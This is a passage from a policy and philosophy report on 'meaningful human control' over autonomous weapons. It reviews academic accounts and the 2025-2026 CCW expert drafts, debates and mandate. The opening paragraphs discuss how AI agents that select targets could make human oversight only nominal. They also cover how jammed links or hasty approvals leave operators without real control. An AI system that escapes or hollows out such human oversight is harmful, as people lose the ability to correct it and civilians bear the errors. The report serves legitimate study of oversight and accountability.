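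Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgement must be an important part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another. She doubts that a final human decision meets this minimum. If a police officer gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi, that omission is the main reason for the wrongful charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. A military officer who approves a target based on what an AI agent has selected would be in the prosecutor's position. Davidovic also doesn't think people could supervise the agent directly, because it makes too many decisions too quickly. They would need another AI system to do it, and would then be judging that system's reports.

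Commanders have, however, always depended on information that other people selected. An intelligence officer who summarises a hundred reports on one page also decides what the commander sees. The comparison with the police officer shows that selecting information is powerful, but it doesn't show that only an AI agent's selection undermines judgement. A commander can question her intelligence officer, who can be trained, disciplined and held responsible. An agent can also produce an explanation on request, but nobody can hold it responsible if the explanation is wrong.

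Her argument is also stronger for the commander's choice of target than for limits on area and time. If separate software stops every weapon from firing outside the valley or after six o'clock, an agent's reading of the order cannot change that. But it can still determine which vehicle in the valley looks like a command post, which those limits don't control. Davidovic herself recommends new testing methods and oversight mechanisms that include parts no language model interprets. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic.

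Testing would be difficult as long as the agent kept its memory, because the system used in war would have different experiences from the one tested. An army could make the agent more predictable by restoring the tested memory before every mission, but the agent would then lose what it had learned about the enemy the day before.

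## When is human control meaningful, and when is it only nominal?

An officer who approves a target that an AI agent has selected may have almost no influence on who dies, even though she makes the final decision. Her control is only nominal if she formally has the power to decide but lacks the time, information or authority to use it. The alternative is usually called "meaningful human control", and campaigners, officials and philosophers have argued about what that means since 2013.

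### Where the phrase came from

*Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 (2013), called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. According to Horowitz and Scharre's summary, the paper set three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and why a system has suggested a particular object. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

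Human control over "individual attacks" can be nominal if an attack is defined too broadly. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, note that the law doesn't settle how large an attack can be or how long it can last. If a weapon can hit vehicles all over a province for a week, an army might call the whole week one attack and have a commander judge its lawfulness once. She would formally have done her legal duty while knowing very little about most of the places the weapon might strike. Roff and Moyes therefore want human control at the tactical level, where soldiers fight particular engagements. A general's order to clear the province would not be enough, and the weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

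They list four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. The intervention can come from a person or from another system or process, so a self-deactivation mechanism might qualify.

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armies already use without controversy. They imagine a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and whose every press fires a weapon. A human fires each shot, but has no meaningful control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers for his information about it, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre think that he does have meaningful control, because he combines the readings with what he knows about his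 missile, the possible targets and the situation. They conclude that meaningful control has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

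The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the last component. They consciously decided to fire, and the information they had suggested that this was lawful, but poor design and training had already undermined their control.

Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful control is a way of obeying existing law or an additional legal requirement. If it only helps people obey existing law, a more reliable weapon may need less of it, but if it is a separate requirement, a weapon without it could be illegal even if it hit only lawful targets.

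### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It adapts a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors when a neighbour needs help fails to respond to a reason she accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. The paper treats a weapon, its users and their procedures as a single decision-making process, and derives two conditions this process must meet to be under meaningful human control.

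"Tracking" means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts they depend on, change. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a building only if there are no children inside. The system tracks her reason if it would attack when no children are inside and hold back when there are any. A system that would have attacked either way does not track her reason, even if there were no children there on the day.

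Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that had learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them would do what its commander wanted until it mistook a tractor in a wet field for a tank.

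*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic control theory in engineering deals with the causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour fits the controller's reasons. Holding a joystick therefore doesn't guarantee this kind of control, which a person can still have an hour after launching a weapon. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a commander can similarly put up roadblocks to keep buses away from a weapon.

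A system can meet this condition and still do something terrible. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. She is clearly to blame because she has meaningful control.

A harder problem is that the relevant reasons don't always favour one action, as Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Suppose a strike would silence a gun that is shelling a village but would probably kill a farmer working beside it. Two conscientious commanders could weigh the same reasons and decide differently, so an engineer told to make the weapon respond to the relevant reasons still wouldn't know what it should do. Somebody has to choose, which is a good argument for designing the weapon to request a human decision.

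"Tracing" means that what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. A commander who cannot call back a munition may likewise be responsible because of what she knew when she launched it.

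Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Each group has half of the required understanding, but no single person has both halves. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about how much a person has to understand. Knowing how the weapon usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its software.

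### Different rules for different weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not specify whether a particular weapon needs an operator with a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, try to get closer to rules that governments could adopt. They give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", she prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", she meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon's actions break the law. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

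Two of these roles match Japan's purposes of correction and responsibility. The role of moral agent comes from the argument about human dignity, which Japan's list omits. But Amoroso and Tamburrini have no separate role for the commander's military intention. Their standard protects the people a weapon might hit, so a weapon that wasted all its missiles on decoys in an empty desert could satisfy it.

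Amoroso and Tamburrini think any single rule for all weapons will be too loose or too strict. The Dutch government's approach, under which commanders can exercise enough control while planning, works for known targets that stay put. It is too loose for a munition that searches for hours in a place where civilians may turn up. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would outlaw systems that shoot down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in their earlier report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* The right-hand column of the table follows their 2021 article.

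| Level | What the human does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as some deserts and stretches of open sea |
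| 4 | Supervises and can veto | Defence against objects such as incoming rockets |
| 5 | Sets the mission and activates the weapon | Almost never |

Levels 3 and 4 would be exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule about what the weapon does, where it does it and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly, then an operator must supervise it and be able to override it. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is less predictable, which would count in favour of level 1 or 2.

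Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the area and time are so narrow that the human in effect chooses the target. For example, an operator who fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the individual tanks are allocated automatically among the missiles. The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches a "kill box" that the operator has drawn and attacks what it finds there. The operator must have reason to believe that the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects them. The Royal Air Force decided that an early version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that people could select targets with a laser. Limiting the area was not enough for the Royal Air Force in that war, but it might be enough at sea, with no fishing boats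 nearby.

One weakness of the ranking is that it puts every approval above every advance limit, although an operator who approves targets in a hurry may have less influence on the result than a planner who took a week to choose the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that people who supervise decisions made at superhuman speed may have only the illusion of control, and they want the law to require both training and software that can explain its choices.

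### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title phrase for cases in which people wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, as described by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light misled the operators.

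Suppose a defence ministry, under pressure to show that its new weapon is accountable, adds an officer who has to approve every strike. The software has been right 2,000 times in a row. It then shows her a blurred vehicle for five seconds, she approves, and the vehicle turns out to be a bus. Investigators find her name in the log in about a minute. Without her, they would have had to find out who chose the training images, who set the five-second limit and who sent the weapon to a road with buses on it. Her approval doesn't establish that she was at fault, but investigators may treat it as if it did.

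Adding the officer has made blame easier to assign but less just. She is blamed for something she had almost no chance of preventing, while the people who could have prevented it escape scrutiny. The five-second limit also stays in place, so her replacement will probably make the same mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. The officer could lose her career and then be acquitted, and the victims' families would still have nobody answerable for what happened to the bus.

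Appointing her has some merit. If she knows she will have to answer for each strike, she may refuse to approve any target she cannot judge, and the ministry would then have to give her better pictures or more time. But this works only if her superiors tolerate refusals. If they replace her with someone quicker, the appointment changes only who is blamed.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, cites four conditions for effective oversight in general: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The officer in the example has the power, and presumably the self-control and intentions, but she lacks the knowledge. Longo also cites the principle that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. By that principle, most of the responsibility for the bus belongs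 to whoever decided that five seconds was enough. Kozlovski argues similarly about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Arbitrarily naming the safety driver or an engineer as responsible would not achieve tracing, which requires that person to have had the training and the technical means to act on the responsibility.

### Four arrangements compared

Whether Japan's three purposes call for the same kind of involvement is easiest to see by keeping the weapon the same and changing only what people do. Suppose that a munition hunts enemy troop carriers in a region where buses also run, and that its users can choose among four arrangements:

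- An operator has to approve each strike within five seconds, or it does not happen.
- An operator can veto strikes, but the enemy has jammed her radio link and the munition carries on without it.
- Nobody has contact with the munition after launch. It carries one warhead, searches two kilometres of closed road for twenty minutes, and then its battery runs out.
- The munition belongs to a fleet that searches a whole province until further notice. Headquarters can recall the fleet, but nobody watches it.

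| Arrangement | Does it support fair blame? | Can people correct errors? | Does it serve the commander's intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval within five seconds | Of the operator, only if she could judge the target | Only errors she can see at a glance | Partly, since the software chooses what she sees |
| Veto over a jammed link | Not of the operator, but perhaps of those who relied on her veto | No | Only as far as the other limits ensure it |
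| Tight limits, no contact | Yes, for the choice of limits | Not during the attack, but the munition can make only one | Yes for place, time and number, less surely for the target |
| Wide, open-ended mission | Often, for the decision to launch | Only after news of an error arrives | Hardly |

Whether five seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to decide. If planners have studied a parked troop carrier for days and she only has to confirm that no bus has pulled up beside it, five seconds may well be enough. If the software has just found an unknown vehicle and she has to identify it from a blurred image, she is in nearly the same position as the person with the light bulb. Her control also depends on what happens if she does nothing. Here, the munition doesn't strike unless she approves. If it struck unless she objected, she would have only a veto.

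The jammed veto is the most deceptive arrangement. The operator can't stop the munition and usually can't see what it is doing, but her stop button makes it look as if she has more control than she would over a munition that nobody can contact. Blaming her for the bus would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. The commander may also have allowed a larger area, believing that somebody would be watching. If the commander had reason to expect jamming, she is at fault for relying on the link. She could have avoided the problem by setting tighter limits that take effect when the link fails, so that the munition would then operate like the one with tight limits and no contact.

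When the limits are tight, a commander chooses the road, the time and the number of warheads, and can explain why. It is fair to blame her if the road was not closed and she should have known. The munition will also either do roughly what she wants or do nothing. But once it has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, nobody can save the passengers. This arrangement therefore keeps the commander responsible and follows her intent, although it allows no correction in real time. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it if the commander knew enough about the munition and the road, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably object that the munition still picks the vehicle, as Brimstone does in its kill box.

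It can be surprisingly easy to find someone to blame for the open-ended mission. A commander who releases weapons over a province for an indefinite time, knowing that she cannot predict what they will hit, is reckless, and it is fair to blame her for that. She may be easier to blame than a careful commander whose munition fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. So an army can satisfy the demand for a responsible person while using a weapon in an indefensible way. The mission also stretches what counts as a single "attack" in the way that worries Roff and Moyes.

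The three purposes therefore require different kinds of human involvement. Fair blame depends on what people knew and were free to choose, which for most autonomous weapons means before launch. Correction depends on what a person or a mechanism can do after launch. A safety officer with a working stop button could correct errors without having chosen any target or knowing the commander's plan. Carrying out the commander's intent depends on predictable behaviour and suitable limits, and requires no live contact if nothing important changes during the mission. All three require somebody who understands how the particular weapon behaves in the surroundings where it is used.

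Assigning responsibility, correcting malfunctions and preserving commanders' control can also conflict. A munition that aborts whenever it loses contact will not make mistakes that nobody can correct, but an enemy can defeat the commander's plan by jamming the link. Adding a second person to approve strikes may catch a few more errors, but it also lets each of the two blame the other. Near civilians, it seems best to have both limits that work without a link and an operator who has enough time and information to refuse a target. In an empty desert, the limits alone may be enough.

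### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that seems to settle the issue while people still disagree about what is meaningful. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, China complained in 2018 that the concept was rather general and needed clarification. Without a definition, engineers don't know how quickly a stop button has to work for control to be meaningful, and a government that wants to keep a weapon can always declare its control meaningful.

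Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" only signals that policymakers still have to settle what form of human control is necessary. They add that simply demanding compliance with existing law would not avoid the problem, because its terms, including "attack", are also open to interpretation. Lawyers are used to open standards. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a statute that lists every speed for every kind of weather, and the law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions. An open standard can also have clear cases. A person clearly does not have meaningful control over a munition through a jammed link, even if people disagree about a munition with tight limits.

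The comparison with reasonable care is limited, though. Judges have worked out much of what "reasonable" means by deciding many cases, most of them about familiar things like driving. Few courts rule on how an army used a weapon, and the army usually holds the evidence, so each government would mostly be judging itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect national reviews to apply different criteria, and note that the American directive on autonomous weapons lets senior officials override its restrictions. The agreed list of exceptions they propose is meant to partly fill the role that courts play elsewhere.

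Replacing the phrase "meaningful human control" with a number doesn't solve the problem either. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores such control over cyber weapons from 0 to 1. The ability to override the weapon counts for 30 per cent of the score, understanding it and predicting its actions for 25 per cent each, and the time to intervene and the quality of the records for 10 per cent each. If a target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, the pass mark is 0.875. A weapon with 0.6 for override and full marks for everything else would pass with 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, although the paper's minimum for override is about 0.93. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and say testers must also check each component separately.

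They describe the weights as illustrative, and the pass mark depends on the assumption that the military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio no court has adopted. Their scale also gives half marks for an abort command that relies on a potentially unavailable channel. That may be a fair average over many missions, but a commander sending a munition into heavy jamming should count it as zero. She can only know this by examining the particular mission, which an open standard requires her to do anyway.

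## What have governments agreed about human control, and where do they differ?

Governments have never agreed to require "meaningful human control". In the early years of their talks, the parties to the CCW came closest in 2019, when they endorsed a set of guiding principles. Under one of these, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

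This principle rules out blaming the weapon, but it doesn't settle which person should answer for an attack, or what that person must have been able to know or do. An army could comply by naming an officer who has five seconds to approve each strike. The experts' report of the same year went somewhat further. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on 1 September 2026, records the United States reminding other delegations of two points in that report. The experts had agreed that people must apply the rules on attacks through a responsible chain of command, and that IHL may require people to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

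Any of the 128 parties can block a decision, so an agreed text is roughly the minimum that all of them will accept. In 2023 they told the experts to draft elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks.

### The draft of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025 was provisional, and the GGE on LAWS stated at the top that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The draft combined prohibitions with rules for the weapons that remained lawful. The most important prohibition covered any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Other uses needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with the law, and the draft listed measures to achieve it. These measures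 can be matched to the purposes in Japan's paper as follows.

| What states were to do | Main purpose | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Responsibility | Investigators can find out whose decision it was |
| Ensure that users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, time, area and number of attacks | Intended use | The commander knows roughly what the weapon may do, and an error can do less damage |
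| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through learning | Intended use | The commander's limits still apply after launch |
| Ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, and/or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Correction | Somebody or something can end a mission that has gone wrong |
| Train personnel and give them clear instructions and understandable displays | All three | People can foresee errors, notice them and fairly answer for them |
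| Investigate incidents that may have broken the law, and act on the findings | Responsibility | People have to explain themselves, and engineers can correct the fault before later attacks |

Because the measure on deactivation used "and/or", the draft did not require anyone to be able to stop an attack. A munition whose battery runs out after twenty minutes would have met the measure, even if nobody could contact the munition in that time.

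The verbs also differed in strength. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective mechanisms for investigation, but they only "should" limit the weapon's operation, make deactivation possible and train their personnel. Among the measures in the table, those on responsibility therefore had the firmest wording. This is understandable, because states already have legal duties to suppress violations and could restate them without accepting anything new. But it would have allowed a government to treat the measures most likely to save civilians as good practice rather than an obligation.

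At a January meeting, observers noted that the December draft did not mention predictability, traceability or reliability (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Later drafts included these words, and on 2 September Mexico welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability (United Nations, 2026, *6th Meeting*, transcript).

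### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts' final session was due to end on Friday 4 September. That afternoon the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The experts adopted their report by consensus early on Saturday. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the drafts of 7 July and 3 September.

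The chair summarised the result a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The adopted text defines lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirms that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to them and contains related prohibitions. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also covers ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

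The campaign group Human Rights Watch welcomed much of this but called the report significantly watered down. It said the report had dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also said that the text now refers only to IHL instead of international law as a whole. The chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had said that it understood this phrase to include human rights law, so far as that law applies in war. The chair's description would fit the draft of 3 September, in which he had aligned one paragraph with the convention's preamble.

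The deletions came late in the talks. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards on reliability. The chair also defended a paragraph containing terms that some delegations rejected as not established in IHL and lacking a shared meaning. He didn't name the terms, but they were probably "predictability" and the words that accompanied it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In the Reuters article *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

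Some of these words are easier to do without than others. If people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, commanders still get most of what they need from the word "predictability". Traceability is harder to replace, because without records investigators may be unable to determine whether a commander was reckless or unlucky. Losing the references to design and development may do the most harm to error correction, since an operator can stop a munition in flight only if its designers gave it a radio link.

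The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

The adopted text is not binding, and at least one government said its firmer wording changes little. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated that "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It added that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Other governments did not have to accept this reading, but they knew about it when they adopted the text.

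### "Control and human judgment"

Much of the last session concerned which words "human" should apply to. The chair had proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". In the debate of 1 September, Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could suggest that somebody has to keep controlling a weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that armed forces control weapons through many measures, some applying to people and some to equipment, and that it is essential for human judgment to determine these measures.

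Pakistan replied that all the measures are human too, because only people draw the search area, set the target profile or keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. If the text put "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. This concern seems reasonable, because Finland argued that afternoon that a weapon's onboard intelligence and self-control could abort an attack at any point of the authorised operation. Nobody controls a recognition error if the abort relies on the same faulty software as the attack.

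Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked the experts to link "human" to both words. China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wanted to restore the old word order. Sri Lanka feared that if "human judgment" no longer came before "control", control would become technical oversight, making it harder to prove a commander's intent and knowledge in a criminal trial. Belgium pointed out that even the old phrase was a compromise for states that had originally wanted "meaningful human control". But Belgium and Norway were willing to accept the new order if the rest of the text made clear what people had to do.

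That condition was sensible because an army could satisfy either phrase with an officer who approves whatever appears on her screen. The protection therefore depends on the sentences that follow.

### Acting with care and being able to act

The chair's proposal of 1 September allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control, because a state that decided in good faith that a weapon would act lawfully would then have done its duty, however little power it had to constrain the weapon.

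Ireland had proposed that people should also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Norway supported the idea and wanted to mention reassessment when circumstances change. It based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians. Pakistan supported both proposals and distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

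Suppose a commander has checked that a road is closed to civilians, and launches a munition that will search it for two hours. After forty minutes, villagers fleeing an attack elsewhere start to use the road. A scout reports them to the commander, but she cannot act on the report because the munition has no radio link. Her determination before launch might have been enough under the chair's proposal, but under Ireland's she would have needed some way to act on the report.

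Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return and suggested deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system".

Both objections are convincing for the last seconds of an attack, but they don't rule out acting earlier. Even if an air-defence crew can't judge each incoming missile, it can put the system on standby when a friendly aircraft is due. Norway answered Singapore similarly, saying it did not read the proposal as requiring constant direct control. Norway said that if the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

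Finland's deletion would remove the problem of the last seconds, but it would not specify when people need the capacity. A government could then argue that the commander had it at launch because she could still have decided not to launch. The experts could instead have required it up to the point of no return, but that would rule out munitions that search for hours without contact, unless their limits were so tight that nothing important could change during the search. Better drafting alone could not settle the dispute, because governments also disagreed about whether armies may use such munitions at all.

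Sri Lanka wanted more human control than Ireland did. It regarded indirect control as a loophole that would let machines attack without live supervision, though it recognised the practical difficulties and was open to compromise. Its concern applies well to a munition that roams a province, but much less to one that searches two kilometres of closed road for twenty minutes.

Israel disagreed even with the chair's milder condition. It argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that measures taken beforehand can also provide control and judgment. It wanted the text to require a lawful result without prescribing how people reach it. Israel's position makes sense for a defensive system that stays switched on for weeks, because nobody could make a new determination before every interception.

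But IHL regulates more than results. As the United Kingdom pointed out, whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attackers expect, so somebody has to form those expectations. A commander who launched a munition without checking the road would have broken the rule of precautions even if it happened to hit only troop carriers. Israel's argument therefore supports letting one determination cover many attacks under stable conditions, but somebody must still make that determination. It also raises the question of how long a determination can remain valid.

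### Controlling the effects

The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but said existing law requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. It also agreed with New Zealand that compliance should include acting on a determination as well as making one.

This position answers Singapore's objection, because people can limit an air-defence system's effects by deciding where it operates and what it may shoot at. It could also make a munition without a link acceptable. However, whom the weapon hits may still depend on a sensor. The ICRC tried to reduce that uncertainty by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a bus that soldiers are using.

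In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The prohibition would apply even if the weapons' effects could be better controlled. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that the organisation does not think better technology can fix the ethical problem of letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions.

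The United Kingdom wanted the text to explain how "measures of control" connect a legal judgment to what the weapon does. For example, if a commander judges that an attack would be lawful only before dawn, a timer that ends the search at dawn puts her judgment into effect. Japan supported this proposal, agreed with the African group that judgment comes before control, and noted other delegations' concern that a determination alone is not enough. It also wanted people to decide case by case what the law requires, which fits the importance it attaches to commanders' intentions and leaves room for weapons that nobody supervises live.

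### Which measures are always necessary?

The United States considered three measures necessary in every attack: people must use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assess its anticipated effects (including civilian deaths), and act to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thoroughly they did this, but would not excuse them from doing it.

The United States' proposal made a basis for responsibility and some planning of the effects compulsory, but it required two other kinds of measure only to the extent feasible. The first was for people to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. The second was to deactivate a weapon that no longer served its military purpose, an idea the United States took from the CCW's rules on mines.

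A commander's duties depend on who decides what is feasible, and when. Recalling a munition that has no communications link is not feasible, but including a link may have been feasible when the army ordered the munition, and perhaps the army left it out to save money. If feasibility is judged only at the moment of attack, designers can reduce a commander's duties by giving her a less controllable weapon. This is harder to prevent now that the September text no longer includes design and development.

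On one point, the United States wanted stronger language than the chair, whose draft would have required that those responsible be able to limit a weapon's effects. The United States worried that a commander might have this ability and not use it, so it argued that people must actually limit the effects as the law requires. Pakistan, the other delegation that wrote most forcefully about this, worried that even a careful commander might be unable to act, and a good rule would address both concerns.

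Delegations also disagreed about changes to a weapon's mission. The chair's draft allowed a substantial change only if a human carried it out or authorised it. Israel preferred to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, since lawful updates may happen within limits that people set beforehand. The United States found the provision problematic in practice and in law. Belgium thought it too weak because it did not specify which human. A munition might propose a larger search area and somebody at the manufacturer might approve it, which would satisfy the draft without involving the commander whose intention the weapon is supposed to follow. Belgium wanted a human operating the system to make the decision.

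Governments also disagreed about limiting the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The chair had deleted this limit, which Denmark welcomed, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway considered it a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended, because the weapon would have to stop until somebody authorised it again. A low limit would hamper defence against a large salvo, but the draft had set no fixed number, so armies could have set a high limit for systems used in such defence.

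China wanted human control to be the core of the text and regarded judgment as part of that control. But it found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and suggested keeping only the limits on types of target. It also worried that the provision on mission changes could lead to constant human control. It proposed that developers build in suitable deactivation mechanisms "as needed". A government could therefore endorse human control in general while accepting few restrictions that would affect commanders in practice.

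Russia's position was similar but more openly opposed to new rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, it called human control an important means of complying with IHL, but said that states should choose the forms and methods of that control themselves and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Under that approach, each government decides whether its control over the weapons it uses was adequate.

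Delegations that agreed on particular measures still disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC called the measures a minimum and said they could not be optional. It noted that they contained no fixed thresholds anyway, such as a maximum area or time. Australia could not accept a list that applied in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to introduce it with "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's wording because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. That wording probably helped the experts reach consensus, but it also allowed governments to hold opposite views of what they had accepted.

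### The mandate of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse their text and decide how to continue. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

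Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported negotiating binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this and argued that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

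The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about its agenda. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end, but no other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Negotiators announced a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. They will also make recommendations on its legal nature, as it may become a binding protocol or remain a set of guidelines. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties chose a different verb because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the talks to clarify which weapons the parties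 can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

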